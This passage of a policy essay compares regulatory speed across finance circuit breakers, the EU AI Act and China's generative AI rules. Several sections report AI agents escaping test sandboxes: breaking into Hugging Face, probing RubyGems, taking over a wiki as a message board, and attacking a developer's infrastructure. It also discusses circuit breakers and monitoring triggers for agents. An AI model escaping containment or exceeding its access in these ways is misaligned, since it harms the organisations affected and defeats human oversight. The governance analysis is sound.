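2. Suppose the lowest price that any seller will accept drops to $95, and no buyer offers that much. For the next fifteen seconds, trades can take place only at $95.
3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 in that time, or the sellers withdraw, normal trading resumes.
4. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that binds every exchange, then collects orders and reopens trading with an auction.

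The reference price moves when the five-minute average has changed by at least 1 per cent. If the average falls to $98.90, the limits become about $93.96 and $103.85. A share can therefore lose a fifth of its value over an afternoon without a pause, while a sudden drop of the same size would hit the lower limit.

Officials and exchanges took two years to agree on these percentages and waiting times. Once the rule was in force, machines could apply it at once, without anyone having to notice a crash, judge how serious it was or telephone an exchange. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes the same division of labour inside trading firms, where automatic limits work within milliseconds, managers review risks daily, and the firm revises its rules each quarter.

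The evidence on price bands is favourable but mixed. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017) found that large, brief price reversals were rarer under the bands than before 2010, when individual shares had no market-wide limits. They found some evidence that the bands also improved on the circuit breakers. Moise and Flaherty found fewer pauses in large companies' shares than under the circuit breakers, but more in smaller companies' shares. They found no overall drop in cancelled trades, which they used as a rough count of mistakes. All five researchers worked for the SEC. Comparisons between periods also cannot fully separate the effect of a rule from that of calmer markets.

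### When the bands misfired

On Monday 24 August 2015, American markets opened after a steep fall in Asia. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports the SEC's count of 1,058 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Traders value such a fund by adding up the prices of what it holds, and that morning many of those prices were missing. Five minutes after the opening, the New York Stock Exchange had begun trading in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to the SEC research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

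The rules for restarting trading made things worse. One exchange, NYSE Arca, required some funds to reopen within 1 per cent of their last price before the halt, even if that price had been absurd. When a fund's price then moved sharply back towards a sensible level, it hit the limit meant to prevent extreme prices and trading stopped again, which delayed the return to normal.

In *SEC Action to Address Market Structure Issues Related to August 24, 2015* (2016), executives from BlackRock, Vanguard, Jane Street and other firms asked the SEC to make all exchanges reopen shares the same way, though they thought the bands had softened the day's fall overall. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, took a similar view in *Traders, Start Your Engines*. Companies that sell funds had an interest in blaming the trading rules rather than the funds, but their account of the repeated halts fits how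 the rules worked.

The circuit breakers for the whole market had a different fault. By then they were supposed to stop all trading when the S&P 500 index fell 7 per cent. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8 per cent, but the official index fell only 5.2 per cent, so the breakers did not trigger. The index used prices from each company's main exchange, and shares that had not yet started trading in New York still counted at Friday's closing price. The market recorded live prices too, and an index based on them would have fallen more than 7 per cent.

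Repairs took one to two years, and in the meantime the machines kept applying the old rule. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Thirteenth Amendment* (2017) shows that one set of changes took effect in July 2016. Another, which stopped every exchange from trading a share until its main exchange had resumed trading it, was due in the third quarter of 2017.

### Whether AI has anything like a price

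Several authors want circuit breakers for AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) has the most detailed proposal, which is for markets where many agents deal with one another. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. A mild alarm would slow certain agents or raise their costs, and a severe one would pause all inessential activity until people had worked out what was wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests watching for agents that change course together and requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction.

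These triggers are plausible where agents buy and sell, because the danger there resembles the one in 2010. Many agents may also react in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that twelve of fifteen academic designs for AI traders relied on the same family of models. But none of the proposed quantities has a history like that of share prices, so officials lack a basis for judging what is normal and choosing a limit. For example, they might not be able to tell whether a jump in transactions came from a runaway loop or a busy shopping day.

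Other dangers of AI have no obvious number to measure. An agent that copies a password file may make only one small transfer that looks ordinary. OpenAI's leaders have proposed basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but perplexity describes a model's general ability and would not show what a running copy was doing. Some yes-or-no triggers might work better. A model under test clearly should not contact an outside computer, as one did in the Hugging Face incident. Such contact could set off an alarm, provided the alarm does not depend on the barrier the model has just got past.

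A pause also has to come before the harm is permanent. The exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades in an evening because a trade is an entry in a ledger. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may fail with AI agents, and that some of their actions may be impossible to reverse. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nevertheless recommends circuit breakers for military AI, arguing that opposing systems could escalate a conflict as trading programs escalated the crash. In 2010 one regulator could halt trading in a share on every American exchange, but two opposing armies have no common regulator, and neither would want to pause alone.

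The commentator meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, thinks the useful lesson from finance is to put controls in place before a system fails, rather than to copy the circuit breaker itself. The SEC's rule for brokers is closer to this idea because it limits what each firm's software may do, without anyone having to recognise a crisis. An AI equivalent might cap an agent's spending or the number of computers it can reach. Someone would still need the authority to impose such limits on every company, and Chatham House (2026) wants governments to settle the triggers in advance and give national AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis. Installing the controls would be harder than in finance, where every order has to reach an exchange or a registered dealer before it becomes a trade. AI agents act through many companies' computers and can reach the rest of the internet without passing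 through any single checkpoint.

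## The European Union's AI Act: a full law overtaken while it was written

The European Union has tried to regulate AI with a single statute, the Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers uses from chatbots to border control. It applies to companies anywhere that sell AI in the Union's 27 member states. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and gained the power under it to fine developers of frontier models in August 2026.

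The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It treats others as high-risk because they can seriously affect someone's safety or rights, for example sorting job applications, grading exams or assessing asylum claims. Companies that make high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their data, keep records and make sure people can overrule the system. Companies must also tell chatbot users that they are talking to a machine, but the Act places no duties on most other software. Separate rules, which the Commission's proposal lacked, cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

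### Five years from proposal to penalties

The table gives the main dates, with intervals rounded to the nearest month. The last two rows are the new deadlines the Union set in 2026.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 19 | 0 |
| Negotiators reach political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 32 | 12 |
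| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| Bans begin to apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 | 26 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| Most high-risk rules begin | 2 December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products begin | 2 August 2028 | 87 | 68 |

The 2021 proposal based duties on an AI system's intended purpose. A firm that sold software for ranking job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk rules because of what the software was for. But the model behind ChatGPT has no particular purpose until somebody gives it one. Under the proposal, its developer might have had no duties, while the smaller companies that built it into their products would have been responsible for a model whose training they knew nothing about.

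National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose systems in late 2021, but ChatGPT made closing the gap urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that these companies should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups. The negotiators agreed on binding duties in December, after three days of talks. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), published on Verfassungsblog ten days later, described the episode as a clear case of the pacing problem, because the Commission had not anticipated large language models and the omission caused difficulties for the negotiators until the end.

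The slow pace helped in one respect, because negotiations were still open when ChatGPT appeared and lawmakers could add rules for the most capable models to the same text. If the Union had passed the proposal within eighteen months, the law would have contained almost nothing about those models, and adding them would have taken another statute.

The EU responded slowly. If ChatGPT's release is taken as the warning, the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect 32 months later and its penalties 44 months later. Enforcement began about 63 months after the Act was proposed. If the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months, as METR found for most of that period, it grew roughly 500-fold over those 63 months. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

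### The postponement

The high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, will now take effect last. They were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission wanted the new date to depend on unfinished technical standards that companies would follow to show compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the final package set fixed dates instead. The package did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

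The Omnibus became law within about nine months, so the Union's legislature can move quickly when governments agree on what they want. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under another law into the social network X, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared there and drew attention to X's AI tool, Grok. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate such material. The response took about eleven months, much less than anything else in the Act. As with Kefauver's drug bill in 1962, lawmakers already had a suitable bill before them.

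### Ways to update the law

The Act lets the Commission change some of its details through a delegated act, without a new statute. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

By this route, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in one of the Act's annexes, but only within eight areas the annex already names. Employment is one of them, so the Commission could add a new kind of software for monitoring staff. Adding a new area would require full legislation. Emborg had favoured an earlier version from Parliament that would have let the Commission add new areas as well. She acknowledged that such wide powers could weaken democratic control, but thought the right to object was a sufficient safeguard.

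The Commission can also change the compute threshold for the strictest rules. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same class if it judges it equally capable, which is useful because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

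Parts of the Act use broad wording to stay current, which makes it less certain what they require. A chatbot does not have to identify itself where it is "obvious" that the user is dealing with AI. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called this idea vague, and Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface added that nobody can reliably predict how it will feel to interact with future systems. The word can be applied to systems that don't exist yet, but companies launching products today have to guess how judges will interpret it.

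#### The code of practice

The statute is brief about frontier models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice sets out how to do this. Companies may sign it or show in another way that they comply, so the code is soft law that supplements binding duties.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened the drafting in September 2024. Nearly a thousand people from AI companies, universities, civil society and national governments took part. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, after the statute's deadline of 2 May. The delay left companies about three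 weeks before their duties began.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each company writes a framework describing the levels of risk it will accept. It tests its models for four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control. Before releasing a model, it compares the results with its framework and sends the AI Office a report justifying the release. The code also calls for lighter checks at set points during development.

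This arrangement partly answers Pearl's doubt about what a committee would do. The drafters did not know how to make a frontier model safe, so they asked the companies to say how they would do it and to produce evidence. The AI Office can have the code revised as testing improves, without amending the statute. But the companies choose their own limits, and the AI Office needs staff who can tell a good justification from a bad one.

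Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Soares. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but the AI Office has to judge its methods without the code as a common reference.

#### The AI Office and the scientific panel

At the end of July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the Union's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, about the size of the compliance team alone. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.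 Even if the Commission gets all 38 posts and assigns them to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people in total.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under the Act, the panel can send the office a formal alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the Union, and the alert can start an evaluation. Outside specialists can therefore press the office to act if it is slow, though the office still decides what to do. The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025 and called for applicants that June. Politis reported at the end of July 2026 that the panel had recently held its first meeting, about two years after the Act entered into force and only just before the penalties. The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as the office's lead scientific adviser.

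### The response to the Hugging Face incident

The AI Office was preparing for its new powers when the first serious case arrived. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had met the event with "silence."

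OpenAI had privately reported the incident to the AI Office, which was also questioning companies about their safety practices in meetings it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. On the same page, the Commission told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

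The AI Office first used its formal powers on 24 August, when it sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It also questioned more than thirty companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets another one, and the Commission can fine it if it still does not answer.

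Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the security questions covered whether companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

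News reports differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen described the August requests as being about general safety practice, while *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the questions about the break-ins to October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

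In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, writes that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. By 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission had not announced any findings, fines or orders to make changes.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information 34 days after that announcement. The SEC took 35 days after the 2010 flash crash to approve its circuit breakers, so the two regulators were equally quick to use their powers. But the SEC's order changed how shares traded from the next day, while the AI Office's letters asked for information. The office may not have been able to do much more, since it was still finding out what had gone wrong. But by December it still had not used its stronger powers under the Act, which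 allow it to demand access to a model and test it, require a company to reduce a risk, or take a model off the European market.

#### Which incidents count

The AI Office also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its result, which must be one of these:

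- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in at a software company does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover similar events in future. The code of practice is more specific, giving signatories five days to report a serious incident that involves a major cybersecurity breach.

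Another incident shows how much room the definition of "serious incident" leaves for interpretation. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. It had not filed a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This suggests that the company may read the definition narrowly.

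In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not file a report on that incident either. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that OpenAI did file one and that a Commission spokesman confirmed it. Hennis doubts that the law required a report, since nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. He adds that the code asks companies to consider "near misses" when they reassess their risks, a category the Act does not mention. This addition is sensible because an agent that escapes harmlessly can reveal the same weakness as one that does great damage. But a company can record a near miss in its own files without reporting it to the AI Office, and the RubyGems case came to light only because outsiders went looking.

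### Whether the Act covers testing

The larger legal dispute is whether the Act applies to these events, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the argument over this exemption, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) details both positions.

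Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. He says its drafters never imagined agents escaping during a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an escaped agent had been put into service. His reading fits the Act's structure, which comes from European product safety rules. Those rules rest on the assumption that harm comes from things people buy. But an agent with internet access, unlike a faulty toaster in a manufacturer's workshop, can endanger the public before its developer has sold anything.

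A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face has customers in the Union. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

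The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. Both companies signed a code that calls for checks during development. The exemption also covers only activity before a model goes on the market, so it would help OpenAI less with any model in the test that was already on sale.

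The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Calling the escape a real-world test would strain that definition, because OpenAI intended its test to stay inside an isolated environment.

The Commission's reading seems reasonable when a model escapes, but weak when a dangerous test happens to stay contained. If a company ran a careless experiment and nothing escaped, the AI Office would probably have to show that the company had broken its general duty to assess risk. Companies may also object that the Hugging Face break-in happened before the power to fine existed. The European Court of Justice would make the final decision, probably years after any fine, unless the legislature changes the exemption first.

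Academics have the opposite complaint. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act may apply to researchers who post models and code with their papers, as most in the field normally do, because publishing on a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face can take the work outside the Act's research exemption. A university group that releases a small model could therefore have clearer duties than a company testing a far more powerful one in private.

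### Too slow, or too soon

The Act's best defence is that few other laws let a regulator inspect a frontier developer, restrict its model and fine it. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike NIH, the Commission has authority over any company that wants to sell to Europeans. When the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents inadequate, for example, it could send a formal request that the companies had to answer.

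Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that the Act's duties are most useful in combination. Evaluations produce evidence about what a model can do, documentation lets a regulator check that evidence, and incident reports record what happened in practice. Together, they let a regulator compare what a company predicted with what its model did. The argument is plausible, but the regulator can't rely on that comparison if companies decide for themselves whether an incident was serious enough to report.

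Some critics want the Commission to use its powers faster. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to act "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation helped to write the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to act before a disaster and to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In November The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked European leaders for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the Union to develop the means to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has to know that a declaration is false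 before it can punish a company for it, so larger fines would not solve that problem.

The Commission also has political reasons for caution. Soares reports that when it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Nearly all the developers that the AI Office most needs to supervise are American. If the Commission's first case relied on a contested reading of the exemption and failed in court, later cases could be harder to bring.

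Other critics think that the Union legislated too early or at too high a cost. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Meta said that the code of practice created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission estimated in 2021 that bringing an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, into line would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value, which might matter to a small company but would hardly affect a bank. The postponement partly vindicates these critics, since companies did not yet have the standards they needed to follow the rules by the date the Union had set.

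The evidence suggests that the Act is only one source of the cost to companies. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) found that the companies it studied struggled most with overlapping European laws. The maker of a diagnostic tool, for instance, has to satisfy the rules on both medical devices and AI. Delaying one of the laws gives such a company more time but does not by itself resolve the overlap.

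The criticism that the Union acted too soon is also much weaker for frontier models than for hiring software or medical devices. The Union added its rules for frontier models late, kept them short and left the detail to a code that it can revise. By the time the Commission could enforce them, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

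## China's generative AI rules: binding measures within months

China had binding rules for chatbots less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The public could comment until 10 May, and the CAC approved a final version on 23 May, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Six other government agencies joined the CAC in issuing it, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are dated 10 July, were published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

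China's rules came 258 days, or about eight and a half months, after ChatGPT's release, compared with 32 months for the European Union's first duties on similar models. If time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew about 2.3 times in those 258 days. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, they would grow fivefold in the same period.

### One rule for each use

The CAC could move quickly because it did not need a new law. Chinese ministries can issue departmental rules, which bind companies without a vote in the legislature, as long as the rules rest on existing statutes. The 2023 measures cite four statutes, including laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the measures a binding regulation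 rather than a law, and described the three months from draft to final text as "unusually quick" even for China.

Each rule also covers only one use of AI, which leaves less to argue about.

| Subject | Draft | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 6 months |
| Synthetic media | January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 11 months |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
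| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 12 months |
| Human-like companion services | December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 7 months |

The first of these made companies register the algorithms that choose what people see online and let users switch off personalized recommendations. The rule on synthetic media dealt mainly with faked faces and voices, but its definition also covered programs that write text and answer questions. Regulators issued it five days before ChatGPT's release. China therefore technically had a binding rule on chatbots six weeks after the release, though the rule's drafters had been thinking about deepfakes.

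### How a company registers a service

A provider must register before it opens a generative AI service to the public if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Officials read this phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its own system. A technical document from February 2024 by TC260, a national standards committee, tells it to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and to write at least 2,000 test questions about 31 kinds of risk. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The system must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer.
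2. The company sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, which reviews them and puts its own questions to the system.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which can approve it and assign a filing number.
4. The CAC publishes the service's name, and the company must show users the model's name and number.

A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model follows a lighter procedure at the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full process and 955 apps the lighter one, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed the full process, more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but at that rate officials can hardly study each system as closely as METR, which needs at least a week or two per model.

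Although Chinese officials call the process filing, it works more like licensing. Baidu, the search company, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after receiving approval. The CAC therefore passes the test of compelling compliance for services offered openly to the Chinese public.

### What changed after the public comments

The April draft included requirements that no developer could meet. Generated content had to be true and accurate, and companies had three months to retrain a model that had produced something forbidden. The final measures require effective steps to improve accuracy and prompt correction, with no fixed deadline. Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) notes that the agencies also removed a restriction on profiling users and a duty to check their real identities.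 They also replaced fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,500, with a reference to the penalties in existing laws.

The law-firm analysis by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) attributes the revisions to public feedback. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) attributes them to the government's desire for Chinese companies to compete for world leadership. Both explanations can be true, since many of the people who had views on the draft worked for those companies. In addition, the CAC wrote the draft alone, while the final version also carried the names of the planning agency and the ministries for science and industry, which promote AI.

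Dropping the guarantee of accuracy was sensible, because a rule that everyone breaks gives officials an excuse to punish anyone they like. The narrower scope matters more for frontier AI. The draft covered research and development, but the final measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Even if OpenAI had been a Chinese company, the measures would not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face incident.

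### Companion services

The rule on AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, relative or lover, went through a similar cycle. In June 2025 Chinese media reported that a chat app had drawn a ten-year-old girl into sexual conversation and self-harm. The CAC and four other agencies published a draft that December and issued the final rule on 10 April 2026. It took effect on 15 July, about thirteen months after the report.

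*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the draft and final rules. The draft covered all human-like AI and required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies such as talk of suicide. The final rule covers only "continuous emotional interaction" and calls on providers to take necessary steps to help and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. But it is stricter about children, banning virtual partners and relatives for minors and requiring parental consent for users under fourteen. Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists further bans on encouraging self-harm, fostering emotional dependence and manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send the provincial regulator a safety assessment, according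 to Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*.

Companies reacted before the rule took effect. By the end of June, Tencent had withdrawn a feature that let users build their own characters, and the makers of Doubao and Qwen, two leading chatbots, announced that they would close theirs on 15 July. Song and Wen (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, interviewed Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University. He blamed the cost of compliance and the vagueness of the word "emotional", which led companies to shut the feature rather than guess where the limit lay. He also doubted that officials could supervise private conversations well, and thought it too early to say whether the rule would work.

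The rule excludes office and study assistants unless they offer continuous emotional interaction. But a lonely user may confide in one of these assistants every night, and its maker may not know that it has become a companion. Zhang (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, praises China for acting before most of the world but questions whether regulators can sort services by type when a general assistant can also make people dependent on it.

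### Loss of control, cyberattacks and biology

The registration test mainly covers a chatbot's output. The 31 risks in the standard include incitement against the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and wrong answers in fields such as medicine. The requirement to register also depends on influence on public opinion, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers may need no approval if its developer keeps it in-house.

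Chinese officials do know about the other dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a safety framework written under the CAC's guidance warned in September 2024 that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It adds that a second version a year later included the principle of preventing loss of control, and that President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control." Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* show a third version of the framework in September 2026, and Concordia reported that month that the regulator had warned about loss of control and AI's uses in biology.

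These documents force developers to do little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second framework as non-binding, though it may preview later standards and rules. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour and to leave final decisions to the user. Guidelines in China normally carry no penalties of their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements, and that a standard for AI emergencies only briefly mentioned the most serious risks.

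Testing for such risks exists but is voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a research academy under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. The academy invited companies to register for assessments that summer and promised certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Testing may be voluntary partly because officials regard the danger as distant. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

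Later events have weakened that judgement. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a British government test environment. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax, another Chinese company, found its new M4 model could escape an isolated environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version. DeepSeek, another leading developer, published a policy around the beginning of December with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Both companies set these limits themselves, much as European developers do under the code of practice. Both also publish the parameters of many of their models, which neither they nor the CAC can take back once other people have copied them.

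In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued ethics rules that are the nearest thing to a binding duty before release. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The rules cover research that the 2023 measures exempt. But an institution can appoint its own reviewers, and supporting standards for assessing the risks were still to come.

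The CAC has a good idea of what to do about content but a poor idea of what to do about frontier dangers. It can check whether a chatbot refuses a forbidden question by asking the question, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether an agent will break out of containment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), which covers safety talks between China and the United States, warns that bodies with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models.

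### The general law that has not arrived

China has been no quicker than the European Union at writing a general AI law. Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) reported that the State Council, the Chinese cabinet, had put a draft AI Law on its work plan in May 2023. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national AI law three and a half years later.

The government's intentions have also wavered. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions were not right for a single law, which would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In May the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, but the legislature's plan allowed for debate only when circumstances permitted. The planning agency repeated the State Council's promise in July and November. Legal scholars have written several drafts of their own, including a thirteen-page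 one from Nanjing University that would leave the details to ministries.

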